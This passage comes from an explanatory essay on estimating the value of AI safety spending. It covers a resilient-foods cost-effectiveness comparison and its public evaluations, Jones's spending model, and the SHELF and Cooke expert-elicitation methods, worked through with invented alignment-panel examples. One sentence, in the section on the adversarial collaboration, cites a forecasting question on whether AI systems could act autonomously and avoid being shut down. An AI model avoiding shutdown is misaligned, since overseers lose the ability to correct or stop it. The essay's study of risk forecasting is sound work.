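The accepted manuscript's abstract gives the same 84% and 98% for the survey version, but the preprint's abstract gives 86% and 99%. The assumptions behind these figures matter much more than the difference between them.

With the other inputs fixed, the mean value of a dollar spent on AI safety is proportional to the mean effect of doubling the work. In the survey version, a dollar spent on AI safety would be at least as good as the 100-millionth dollar spent on food if doubling the work averted 18% of the bad scenarios on average, instead of 3%. In Sandberg's version, 12% would be enough. Someone fairly hopeful about alignment research could believe either figure.

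The result for the next dollar is much less sensitive to the AI number, because even a doubling that averted every bad scenario would not close a 400-fold gap. It depends instead on the food inputs and on the assumption of logarithmic returns, which makes the value of another dollar inversely proportional to the money already spent. ALLFED and others had spent under $1 million on resilient foods, so the next dollar looked extremely valuable.

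Denkenberger and colleagues call their conclusion robust because the result for the next dollar reversed only when three inputs were unfavourable at once in the survey version, and five in Sandberg's. But they changed only the food inputs, and moved each no further than its own 5% or 95% quantile, so the test can't detect problems with the AI inputs or with ranges that are too narrow.

Sandberg's inputs made resilient foods look less valuable on average than the survey's did, yet they raised the model's probability that resilient foods beat AI safety. The authors explain that his inputs varied less. For example, he put the loss of long-term potential from a nuclear war at 5% to 10%, while the survey version used 1% to 90%. The higher probability is justified if a narrow range comes from a well-informed expert, but an overconfident expert's narrow range would raise it in the same way.

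The companion paper by Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, used a slightly modified version of the same AI model to compare spending on AI safety with preparing for a solar storm, cyberattack or other disaster that shuts down industry. The result depended heavily on whose estimates were used. With inputs partly from a poll at an effective altruism conference in 2018, the model gave about 88% confidence that the 30-millionth dollar spent on this preparation would do more good than a dollar spent on AI safety. With Sandberg's inputs, it gave about 50%.

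### The defence and the evaluations

In defence of the 2022 comparison, its authors point out that two of the four had also published on AI safety, so they were not simply advocates of resilient foods judging a rival field. They also argue that the survey added views beyond their own. These points are reasonable, but an author's familiarity with AI safety does not make up for the missing panel. Sandberg's version is not an independent check on the AI number either, since both versions used the same AI model.

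The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, chose the paper for its first evaluation. One of the three evaluators was Anca Hanea. In *Unjournal's 1st eval is up*, david_reinstein (2023) describes her as a prominent researcher on eliciting and combining expert judgements. In *Evaluation 2 of "Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes"*, Hanea (2023) gave the paper 80 out of 100 overall and called it a very clearly presented, very dense piece of research.

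Hanea's criticisms mostly concerned documentation and structure. She wanted a table showing where every variable came from and how the authors had measured it. She noted that they had not justified some of their probability distributions, and asked how they knew the model's structure was robust. She found the term "expert model" confusing, perhaps because she had expected experts to formally quantify uncertainty. She also asked whether hidden variables might influence both the food side and the AI side, which the paper treats as independent.

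Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst, was much harsher about the survey and gave the paper 40. He called the survey "a very major source of avoidable uncertainty" and suggested recalculating the results without responses from the authors and other ALLFED researchers. He described Sandberg's version as "effectively just another survey with an n of 1". He also objected that a mediocre case for food could look excellent beside a poor enough model of AI safety, and would have preferred to compare both programmes with doing nothing.

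Scott Janzwood, a political scientist, was less concerned about the conflict of interest. Three of the four authors were associated with ALLFED, which could gain money from their conclusion, but Janzwood thought this kind of self-advocacy was common and partly unavoidable, because people who study a subject deeply tend to be invested in it. He thought the authors had disclosed enough. He also disclosed that Sandberg was a friend who had sat on his dissertation committee. But he worried that policymakers might mistake a figure like 84% for a frequency from past trials.

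In *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations of "Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods"*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2023) replied that nobody had shown Sandberg the survey version's inputs before he chose his own. They accepted that influential early estimates might still have anchored everyone in such a small field. They told Hanea that nuclear war and AI would interact in many ways, but that modelling this was beyond the paper's scope, and they accepted that their cost for food preparation was probably too low. They added that they had aimed to attract money to resilient foods, not to divert it from AI safety.

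The reply gives another reason for caution about the AI figure. According to the reply, food could instead have been compared with the last dollar spent by the funder Open Philanthropy, whose effect it puts at a reduction in existential risk of 0.05 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per billion dollars. That is $5 \times 10^{-15}$ per dollar, about 350 times lower than the product of the means for AI safety and below the bottom of the paper's AI range.

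### What economic models need from experts

Later tools for comparing causes still need someone to supply such numbers. Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model (2023), for example, compares work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk using values its users enter.

Economists can avoid the problem by asking what removing the whole risk would be worth. Growiec and Prettner estimate that society should give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid AI doom, even at the very low probabilities they attribute to the AI scientist Yann LeCun. Because they assume that this spending guarantees a good outcome, their figure is the most that a perfect programme would be worth and is little help in valuing a real one.

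The Stanford economist Charles Jones does include effectiveness. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, supposes that humanity faces a single extinction risk of 1% at the end of a ten-year period and can spend money beforehand to lower it. Some of the risk may be impossible to remove, so he uses two parameters. One is $\varphi$, the share of the risk that unlimited spending could eliminate. The other is $\xi$, the fraction of that removable part which a full year's GDP would eliminate. In terms of the relative risk reduction $r$, spending $k$ years' worth of GDP achieves

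$$r = \varphi\left[1 - (1 - \xi)^k\right]$$

Jones sets both parameters at 0.5 in his baseline and values a life at $10 million. The model then recommends spending 15.8% of GDP a year. Over ten years that makes $k = 1.58$, so $r$ is about a third and the risk falls from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one effectiveness parameter at a time gives:

| Assumption | Recommended spending per year | Remaining risk |
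|---|---|---|
| Baseline ($\varphi = 0.5$, $\xi = 0.5$) | 15.8% of GDP | 0.67% |
| $\xi = 0.2$ | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| $\xi = 0.8$ | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| $\varphi = 0.2$ | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| $\varphi = 0.8$ | 20.8% | 0.39% |

Recommended spending falls when $\xi$ drops to 0.2, because each dollar then reduces the risk less, and also when it rises to 0.8, because a smaller sum then achieves most of the possible reduction. If either $\varphi$ or $\xi$ falls to a fifth of its baseline value, recommended spending is zero. Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which $\varphi$ ranged from 0 to 1 and $\xi$ from 0 to 0.99, while the risk and other inputs varied too. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the simulations. Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford, that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

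The recommended amounts also look too high on Jones's own assumptions. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of that half, or 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million per life, this reduction is worth $25,000 per person, much less than the roughly $85,000 per American it would cost. Even the first dollars, which are the most effective, each buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety. The March 2025 draft appears to value lives in years of consumption while counting ten years of spending as if it were one. Correcting this would reduce the baseline recommendation to zero. Jones still concludes, in the abstract of the published chapter, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios considered.

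Spending on AI safety may still be worthwhile, because its value depends heavily on how returns diminish. A year of American GDP is roughly $29 trillion, nearly 10,000 times the $3 billion that 500 researchers would cost at $6 million each. Increasing spending from $3 billion to $29 trillion takes about 13 doublings. If each doubling removes 3% of the remaining risk, the total reduction is about a third, not far from the quarter that Jones's baseline implies for a year's GDP. But the two models differ much more on the effect of the first extra $3 billion. It removes 3% of the risk in the food comparison, where it is a full doubling, but about 0.004% in Jones's model, some 800 times less.

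If an expert is asked what spending a full year's GDP on preparation would achieve, the answer might fit both models and so tell a funder almost nothing about what a realistic budget would achieve. A panel meant to inform such a budget should be asked about spending close to the amount available.

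## How the Sheffield framework would run the elicitation

The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley released the first version of the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) in 2008. O'Hagan recounts in *SHELF* that colleagues working on microbial risks encouraged them to develop it. The documents, templates and software are free. NICE DSU's *Expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes*, a guide for people who assess medical treatments, adapts the framework to estimate how long patients will live when the data are insufficient.

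A panel on AI could use SHELF to estimate the relative risk reduction $r$ from doubling the number of technical alignment researchers between 2028 and 2035. All figures below for that programme are invented.

### Choosing and preparing the experts

O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, recommends four to eight experts, which is usually enough to cover the range of opinion without prolonging the discussion. He advises against inviting anyone who would naturally defer to another member. For the alignment programme, that would rule out a panel that includes both the head of a research team and a junior member of the same team.

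He also advises leaving people off the panel if their opinions are too firm for them to listen, however eminent, and asking them for written judgements instead. This is awkward for AI, where many prominent experts have publicly defended firm views for years. A panel of persuadable people will agree more easily than the field does, and a funder could mistake the panel's agreement for agreement in the field.

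At the start of the workshop, the facilitator fills in a form recording who is present, their expertise, their training and any conflicts of interest. Someone who would be paid by the alignment programme can still take part. The record of the later discussion is anonymous, so a reader might learn that two of the six experts have a stake in the programme, but not which judgements were theirs.

Before the workshop, the client assembles an *evidence dossier*, and the experts add anything they think is missing. The dossier helps counter people's tendency to rely on evidence that comes easily to mind, especially recent evidence and their own work. For the alignment programme it might cover how quickly new researchers become productive, what earlier growth in the field achieved, and whether companies changed their plans after safety researchers found a problem.

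The experts also need training, because few of them normally think in quantiles. In a 2011 trial by Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), four analysts estimated the road distance from Wembley Stadium to Old Trafford. When asked for quartiles, they struggled at first to understand what the facilitator wanted, according to Dstl's *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014). O'Hagan describes a workshop he ran in 2014 for a project on the future demand for health services in Britain. Training, a practice exercise and the dossier took all morning, and the five experts started on their first real quantity at 14:15.

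### Private judgements and a fitted curve

Each expert first privately writes down a plausible range for $r$, wide enough that they would be very surprised if the true value lay outside it. To check the range, the facilitator asks the expert to imagine hearing a report that the true value is just beyond one end. If the expert would believe the report, the range is too narrow. The expert can imagine such a report even though nobody will ever measure $r$.

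SHELF leaves the exact probability of this range vague because people are bad at telling high probabilities apart. O'Hagan asked people on one of his courses to imagine driving a customer to Heathrow and to give an upper bound for the journey time. Their first answers averaged about 90 minutes, whether he asked for a bound they were 95% sure of or one they were "almost sure" of. SHELF uses the range mainly to make experts consider extreme values before they settle on a central one.

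With the *quartile method*, the expert next gives a median, then a lower and an upper quartile that split each half into two equally likely parts. Dstl suggests asking whether the expert would be equally happy to bet £10 on either side of the dividing value. Suppose Expert A gives a plausible range from −5% to 70%, a median of 19%, and quartiles of 10% and 29%. Expert B, who is much less hopeful, gives a range from −10% to 30%, a median of 3%, and quartiles of −1% and 8%.

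The software then fits a curve to each set of answers by least squares, which makes the squared gaps between the answers and the curve as small as possible. One option is the *beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. To allow for harm, the facilitator can stretch it over the experts' combined range, from −10% to 70%. With $r$ in per cent, the curve is

$$f(x) \propto x^{\alpha-1}(1-x)^{\beta-1}, \qquad x = \frac{r+10}{80}$$

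where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control the shape. For Expert A, $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 5$ give a median of 19.1% and quartiles of 10.3% and 28.9%, very close to the stated answers. The curve also has implications that the expert never stated. It gives a 5% chance that the programme raises the risk and a 5% chance that it removes more than 43% of it. The facilitator reads these back, and Expert A can revise the answers if they look wrong.

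For Expert B, $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 14$ fit well. The resulting curve peaks at 0.7%, but its median is 3%. This gap shows the danger of a shortcut in Dstl's guidance, which is to ask experts for the "most likely" value instead of the median. The two values differ when a distribution is lopsided, as many experts' distributions for $r$ may be.

The *tertile method* replaces the quartiles with two values that divide the range into three equally likely parts. Expert A's tertiles would be about 13% and 25%. In the *roulette method*, the facilitator divides the plausible range into about ten bins, and the expert distributes counters among them. An expert who puts three counters in one bin and one in the next judges the first to be three times as likely.

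Experts find the roulette method, in which they place counters in bins to show probabilities, easy to use, but they tend to spread the counters too evenly or arrange them in a pleasing shape. In a small experiment O'Hagan ran on forecasts of China's Olympic medals, people gave an average probability of 7.7% to "less than 60", but 10.4% when he split that category in two. On a panel about AI safety, the number of bins below zero could therefore affect the probability experts give to harm. SHELF's guidance favors quartiles or tertiles.

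### The rational impartial observer

Once the experts are satisfied with their own answers, the facilitator shows the group all the curves and asks them to explain their differences. Expert B might argue that most of the new researchers would still be learning in the early 2030s, and that some of their results would help companies build more capable models sooner. Expert A might accept the first point but reply that a few large discoveries could justify the programme. The facilitator invites quiet members to speak, stops people from repeating themselves, and doesn't give an argument more weight because two people make it.

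The facilitator asks the experts what a *rational impartial observer* might reasonably believe after seeing all their judgements and hearing the discussion. This observer would see some merit in every expert's opinion but find some arguments more persuasive than others. O'Hagan doesn't expect the experts themselves to end up with the same beliefs.

For these group judgements, O'Hagan recommends switching to the *probability method*, in which the facilitator names three values of $r$ and asks what probability the observer would give to the true value being above or below each. If the facilitator asked for the observer's median instead, the experts might just haggle over a compromise between their own medians. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017) also prefers the probability method for the group stage because it suits discussion better.

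Suppose the group agrees on a 25% chance that $r$ is below 2%, a 60% chance that it is below 10%, and a 20% chance that it is above 15%. A beta distribution with $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 10$ gives 26%, 61% and 22%. The distribution has only two parameters, so it can't be expected to match all three probabilities exactly.

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Mean | Chance of raising the risk |
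|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10% | 19% | 29% | 20% | 5% |
| Expert B | −1% | 3% | 8% | 4% | 32% |
| Equal average of the two curves | 2% | 9% | 20% | 12% | 18% |
| Agreed curve | 2% | 7% | 14% | 8% | 18% |

The agreed curve matches neither expert's view nor the average of the two. It is closer to B's because, in this example, both experts thought B's point about inexperienced recruits would impress the observer. A formula applied only to the two original curves could not have taken that into account.

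The facilitator should still challenge the result. Expert A thought $r$ had a 50% chance of exceeding 19%, but the agreed curve gives that only a 13% chance. Unless A can say which argument would lead the observer so far from A's own view, the group may have slipped into *groupthink*, in which the wish to agree makes people overconfident. In O'Hagan's health workshop, the group gave a probability of 20% to an outcome that four of the five experts had originally given at least 25%. He recalls questioning this and hearing good reasons, but he forgot to record them and accepts that readers will wonder whether the figure is defensible.

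### Conditioning on how hard alignment is

A and B might disagree about $r$ because they disagree about something more basic, such as how hard alignment will be. SHELF's *extension method*, which O'Hagan and Oakley added in 2019, lets a group estimate one quantity by conditioning on another. *Elicitation with the extension method*, part of the software's documentation, lists three judgements to make if the second quantity is continuous: a distribution for the second quantity, the median of the first at different values of the second, and a full distribution for the first when the second is at its median. If the second quantity has only a few possible values, the group can estimate a separate distribution of the first quantity for each value and combine them, weighted by each value's probability.

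For the alignment programme, the second quantity could be the number of researcher-years needed to find a reliable way of controlling very capable AI. The group might divide this into three cases:

| Difficulty of alignment | Probability | Baseline risk | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 2% | 10% | 0.2 points |
| Middling | 40% | 15% | 30% | 4.5 points |
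| Hard | 30% | 40% | 2% | 0.8 points |

In the easy case the existing researchers would probably succeed anyway, and in the hard case even twice as many would probably fail, so most of the benefit comes from the middle case. A distribution for $r$ built from such cases can have more than one peak, and a single beta distribution like the one fitted above would smooth over them.

Weighting the absolute reductions by the probabilities gives an overall reduction of 2.1 percentage points from a baseline of 18.6%, so $r$ is about 11%. Averaging the three relative reductions directly would give about 16%, which is too high because much of the risk lies in the hard case, where the programme barely helps.

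If another expert accepts every baseline and reduction in the table but gives the three cases probabilities of 10%, 20% and 70%, that expert's $r$ is about 5%. The two experts disagree only about how likely each case is, so the facilitator knows they need to discuss those probabilities.

The conditioning variable must be something the programme doesn't change. Alignment shouldn't be defined as "hard" if the new researchers fail, for example, because that would build the programme's result into the definition. Conditional questions are also harder to answer, and O'Hagan knows of almost no research on which judgements about two quantities people make most reliably. Asking them takes more time too. His one-day workshop produced three distributions, whereas the table above would need six, plus the probabilities of the three cases. The workshop covered only "business as now", and the organisers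 sent the experts a questionnaire a few days later to ask about other scenarios.

### How accurate agreed curves are

There is very little evidence on how accurate SHELF's answers are. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) said they knew of only one study that had checked them against the truth. For that study, *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) questioned three specialists in motor neurone disease who were involved in developing or studying a new test for it. The specialists answered ten seed questions, to which the analysts already knew the answers, first alone and then as a SHELF group.

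| | Squared error of the median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best individual expert | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Equal average of the curves | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Cooke's classical model | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

SHELF did best on both the logarithmic score, which depends only on how high the curve is at the true value, and the quadratic score, which takes account of the whole curve. But the comparison gave SHELF an advantage, because the experts were answering the same questions for a second time and had a facilitator to clarify them. On two questions they moved closer to the truth partly because they paid more attention to the period the question specified. They might have made some of the same improvement by answering alone a second time.

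SHELF's curves were also narrower than those from the two formulas. Williams and colleagues think this could reflect either real learning or overconfidence. A test with three people and ten questions is too small to show which method is better. It is even weaker evidence of how well a group would estimate the effect of an alignment programme, because the seed questions concerned measured rates of a disease and its diagnosis.

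A common worry is that a senior or forceful expert will dominate the discussion. Defenders of SHELF reply that everyone commits to a private answer first, so the facilitator can see if someone abandons it without a reason. Keeping the experts apart, as Cooke's method does, would avoid the problem, but then they could not correct one another's mistakes. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the group's errors closely tracked those of two of the three experts, which the researchers took as a sign that no single person had dominated. The third expert seemed to have little influence but was also the least accurate on every score, so the group may have been right to give that person's views less weight.

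These safeguards depend heavily on the facilitator, who chooses the values for the group questions, decides when to end the discussion, and challenges the final answer on the imaginary observer's behalf. O'Hagan considers the facilitator's expertise as important as that of the experts. SHELF's website, though, says that an untrained person who follows the documents carefully should be able to run a competent elicitation. Hanea and colleagues knew of no study that had measured how much facilitators affect the group. A funder with enough money could give two facilitators similar panels and the same dossier, then compare the curves the panels agree on.

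### When discussion changes few minds

Discussion doesn't always bring experts closer together. In the spring of 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration for the Forecasting Research Institute, in which 22 people who disagreed about AI risk investigated their disagreement together. Eleven were sceptical of the risk, most of them forecasters with strong records, and the other 11 were experts who were concerned about it. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

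The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to outside events, specifically the attention AI risk had received since the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle to agreement.

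The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring the two sides together. The best question was about whether evaluators would find that AI systems could operate on their own and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the two sides, roughly 20 percentage points, by only about 1 point.

This was a harder test than most panels would face, because the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly. It also didn't test SHELF, because nobody asked the participants what an impartial observer would believe. O'Hagan says that in his experience experts have always been able to agree on that. The 22 participants might have agreed on it too, while keeping their own opinions.

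But it is unclear what their agreement would have meant. If the observer gives the concerned group a weight of $w$, the baseline risk is roughly

$$p_0 = w \times 20\% + (1-w) \times 0.12\%$$

A weight of 10% gives a risk of about 2%, and a weight of 50% gives about 10%. The risk estimate depends almost entirely on the weight $w$, and after eight weeks of discussion neither side had moved far towards the other.

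The two groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. A SHELF facilitator could still use one of these as the conditioning variable and find out whether the groups expect the same benefit from a programme when they assume the same answer. It might also help to ask about a longer period and a wider range of harms, since the groups' medians were much closer, at 30% and 40%, for the chance that AI causes human extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years.

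If the split remains, the facilitator can let each group agree on its own curve. Williams and colleagues suggest this for panels with two prevailing hypotheses. The analyst can use the curves separately or combine them with a formula. Hanea and colleagues note that in some later descriptions of SHELF, the estimates are averaged when the experts can't reach consensus. They add that separate estimates may serve a decision-maker better when they come from different schools of thought.

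Two curves may be enough for a decision. Suppose both groups think a programme would remove 10% of the risk, which means 2 percentage points for the concerned group and 0.012 points for the sceptics. A funder willing to pay $1 billion per percentage point would spend up to $2 billion on the first estimate and up to $12 million on the second. Whichever group is right, it should fund the programme if it costs $10 million and reject it if it costs $3 billion. The funder has to decide how much to trust each group only if the cost falls between $12 million and $2 billion.

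## How Cooke's classical model scores and weights experts

Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts by their performance on a test. The test consists of seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Experts who judge their own uncertainty well on these get more weight on the *target questions* that the funder wants answered. The Sheffield framework, by contrast, leaves the funder to decide whom to trust when two groups of experts disagree and neither gives way.

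Cooke and two colleagues published the method in 1988. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, count more than a hundred panels that have used it, on subjects from volcanoes to investment banking. Some had a task much like estimating what a safety programme would achieve. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, lists several that the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, an American health charity, commissioned to assess how effective grants had been in areas such as tobacco control and childhood obesity.

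### Counting where the truth falls

Each expert gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile for every question. These divide the possible values into four intervals, and the expert is in effect claiming that the truth will fall in them with probabilities

$$p = (0.05,\ 0.45,\ 0.45,\ 0.05)$$

After $N$ seed questions, the analyst calculates the share of true values that fell in each of the expert's four intervals, $s = (s_1, s_2, s_3, s_4)$. With 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should have about one true value below the 5% quantile, nine between the 5% quantile and the median, nine between the median and the 95% quantile, and one above the 95% quantile.

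The *relative information* of $s$ with respect to $p$ measures how far the observed shares are from the claimed ones:

$$I(s, p) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln \frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

It is zero when the two match, and an empty interval adds nothing to the sum. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, then $2N \cdot I(s,p)$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. (There are three because the four shares must add up to one, so the first three determine the last.) The *calibration score* is

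$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N \cdot I(s,p)\right)$$

An expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Cooke now prefers the name *statistical accuracy* because engineers took "calibration" to mean that the analyst was adjusting the experts like instruments.

Here are five possible results for 20 seed questions:

| True values in each interval | $2N \cdot I(s,p)$ | Calibration score |
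|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | 4.2 | 0.24 |
| 0, 2, 16, 2 | 15.2 | 0.002 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20.4 | 0.0001 |

In the last row every share is 0.25, so $I(s,p) = 0.5 \ln 5 + 0.5 \ln(0.25/0.45) \approx 0.51$, and multiplying by 40 gives 20.4. This expert was badly overconfident, since half the true values fell outside the 90% ranges. The expert in the third row gave ranges that were too wide and was penalized much less.

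The fourth row shows that the score measures more than the width of the ranges. Eighteen of the 20 true values fell inside this expert's 90% ranges, which is the expected number. But 18 of the 20 also fell above the expert's medians, so the expert consistently guessed too low.

### Rewarding narrow ranges

An expert can be well calibrated and still tell the funder almost nothing. For example, someone who says that a programme will remove between 0% and 95% of the risk may well be right, but the range is too wide to be useful. The classical model therefore also has an *information score*, which is higher when an expert concentrates the probability on fewer values.

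For each question, the analyst finds the smallest range that contains all the experts' quantiles and the true answer, if anyone knows it. The analyst usually extends this range by 10% at both ends and then spreads each expert's probability evenly within each of the four intervals. If interval $i$ has width $w_i$ and the whole background range has width $R$, the expert's information score for that question is

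$$\mathrm{Inf} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln \frac{p_i R}{w_i}$$

An expert who spreads probability evenly over the whole background range gets an information score of zero. For quantities that vary by orders of magnitude, the analyst can calculate the score on a logarithmic scale. The true answer affects the information score only through the background range, so an expert can raise the score by giving very narrow ranges. Those ranges will usually miss the truth more often, which lowers the calibration score.

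### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, provided that the calibration score reaches a cut-off $\alpha$:

$$w_e = \begin{cases} C_e \times \mathrm{Inf}_e & \text{if } C_e \ge \alpha \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The analyst then averages the experts' probability curves $f_e$ using these weights:

$$f(x) = \frac{\sum_e w_e f_e(x)}{\sum_e w_e}$$

Colson and Cooke report that information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. An expert's weight therefore depends mostly on calibration, and information matters mainly between experts who are about equally well calibrated.

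With the cut-off, an expert can maximise their expected weight in the long run only by stating what they really believe. A simpler method would choose the weights that make the combined curve do best on the seed questions. When Cooke tried this on real data, the weights generally didn't reflect how well the individual experts had done. An expert's influence would then look arbitrary, and experts might distort their answers to get the result they wanted.

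The theory doesn't fix the value of the cut-off $\alpha$. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, describes three choices. The analyst can use the *optimised* cut-off, which maximises the product of the combined curve's calibration and information on the seed questions and typically gives weight to only one or two experts. The analyst can also use a conventional threshold such as 0.05 or 0.01, or set the cut-off so low that every expert gets some weight.

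With *global weights*, an expert has the same weight on every target question, based on their average information score over the seed questions. With *item weights*, the analyst uses the expert's information score for each target question, so experts who give a wide range on a topic they know little about have less influence on it. *Equal weights* do not depend on the seed questions.

Colson and Cooke warn against weighting experts by reputation instead of performance. They cite a review of six panels in which the experts' ratings of one another matched years of experience and publication records but not performance. Weights based on citations could also produce badly calibrated results.

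### How the weights change the estimate

Experts A and B from the SHELF example disagreed about how much of the AI risk would disappear if the number of alignment researchers doubled. At the quantiles the classical model uses, A's curve gives 0%, 19% and 43%, and B's gives −6%, 3% and 18%. Suppose both also answer 20 seed questions. B has counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1, and an average information score of 1.0. A gives narrower ranges on the seed questions and has an average information score of 1.5.

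A's influence now depends on how many true values fell outside A's ranges. In this table they fall equally often above and below, and all experts keep whatever weight they earn:

| True values outside A's ranges | A's calibration score | A's share of the weight | Combined median | Combined mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 1 | 60% | 12% | 14% |
| 4 of 20 | 0.62 | 48% | 10% | 12% |
| 6 of 20 | 0.10 | 14% | 5% | 7% |
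| 8 of 20 | 0.006 | 0.9% | 3% | 5% |
| 10 of 20 | 0.0001 | 0.02% | 3% | 5% |

In the bottom row, A's weight is 0.00014 × 1.5, or about 0.0002, while B's is 1. A's narrower ranges can't make up for having missed so often, and the combined curve is practically B's. Equal weights would give a median of 10% and a mean of 13%. (Both are slightly higher than in the SHELF example because the classical model uses flat steps between the quantiles instead of smooth curves.)

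The result changes most between four and six misses on the seed questions, where the combined median halves. For a funder whose baseline risk is 20%, the expected absolute reduction in risk falls from about 2.5 percentage points to about 1.5.

Item weights would move the estimate towards B even if A had only four misses. On this question B's range is 24 points wide and A's is 43, so their information scores are 0.60 and 0.10. A's share of the weight would fall from 48% to about 10%, and the combined median would fall from 10% to 4%.

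On questions about risk reduction, item weights may favour sceptics even when they know no more than anyone else. People who expect a programme to do very little will tend to give ranges close to zero, which are narrow in percentage points. Measuring the ranges on a logarithmic scale would reduce this advantage, but that scale cannot represent a programme that raises the risk. Global weights therefore seem safer for these questions.

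The analyst also has to average the experts' curves, not their quantiles. Averaging A's and B's quantiles gives a 90% range from −3% to about 31%, while averaging their curves with equal weights gives −5% to 41%. The first range is narrower only because averaging quantiles leaves out part of their disagreement. Averaged quantiles had a calibration score below 0.05 in 18 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, but equally weighted curves never scored below 0.04.

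### A question about lakes without invaders

The classical model has already been used to estimate conditions that nobody can observe. Rothlisberger and colleagues used it to estimate what invasive species carried by ships had cost the American side of the Great Lakes, as Colson and Cooke recount. They asked nine experts about fishing, wildlife watching and water use, both as they were and as they would have been if the St. Lawrence Seaway had never opened to ocean-going ships.

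The nine experts answered 13 seed questions about 2006 figures, such as the weight of fish landed, that government agencies had not yet published. All nine were well qualified, but only two had calibration scores above 0.001. With the optimised cut-off, those two received all the weight, split 65% to 35%. Their combined curves scored 0.93 for calibration on the seed questions, compared with 0.04 for equal weights. The two methods gave similar median estimates of the damage, but equal weighting produced ranges that were 34% wider on average.

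The seed questions could test only what the experts knew about the lakes as they are. The damage estimate also depended on what the experts thought the lakes would be like without the invasive species, which nobody could check. A panel on AI safety would have the same problem, since someone who accurately forecasts what happens at current levels of effort may still misjudge what extra effort would change.

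### Tests against equal weights

Most experts do badly on the seed questions. In the 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015 that Colson and Cooke reviewed, only 87 of 320 experts had calibration scores above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. Performance weights gave a higher product of calibration and information than equal weights in 31 of the 33 studies. By 2022 Cooke had data from 58 studies, and performance weights did better in 53 of them.

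These comparisons favor the chosen weights, because the researchers used the same questions to choose the weights and to judge them. Judging the weights on the target questions would be better, but the answers to those questions rarely become available. Researchers obtained them in only two of 45 earlier studies.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, therefore held back a fifth of the seed questions in each of 49 studies. With ten seed questions, for example, they calculated the weights from eight and tested the combined curves on the other two, repeating this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight. Performance weights did better on average than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance weights doing better in at least 42 studies would be about 1 in 5.5 million. Performance weights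 typically scored 1.63 times as high as equal weights.

Performance weights had the higher combined score because their ranges were narrower. On the held-back questions, their average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. They come out ahead only if extra information can make up for some loss of calibration, as the combined score allows. A funder who mainly wants to avoid overconfidence about an AI safety programme could choose equal weights based on the same results.

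The gain in the accuracy of single best guesses is also modest. In *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) report that the median of the performance-weighted curve was a 65% improvement over averaging the experts' medians, while the median of the equally weighted curve was a 46% improvement. In their 2019 paper, a "58% improvement" meant that the averaged medians had errors 1.58 times as large. If the later percentages work the same way, performance weighting reduced the typical error by only about 12% compared with equal weighting (1 − 1.46/1.65).

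### Whether some experts are really better

In *Are Performance Weights Beneficial*, Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke tested the *random expert hypothesis*, which holds that differences in experts' performance are due to chance. If it is true, randomly swapping answers among the experts should not systematically change how much their scores differ.

With a panel of 15 experts and ten seed questions, for example, the researchers create a scrambled expert by taking the answer to each question from a randomly chosen expert. They repeat this until every answer has been assigned to one of 15 scrambled experts. If one of the real experts was consistently good, that person's answers are now spread across the panel, so the scrambled data no longer show that expert's skill.

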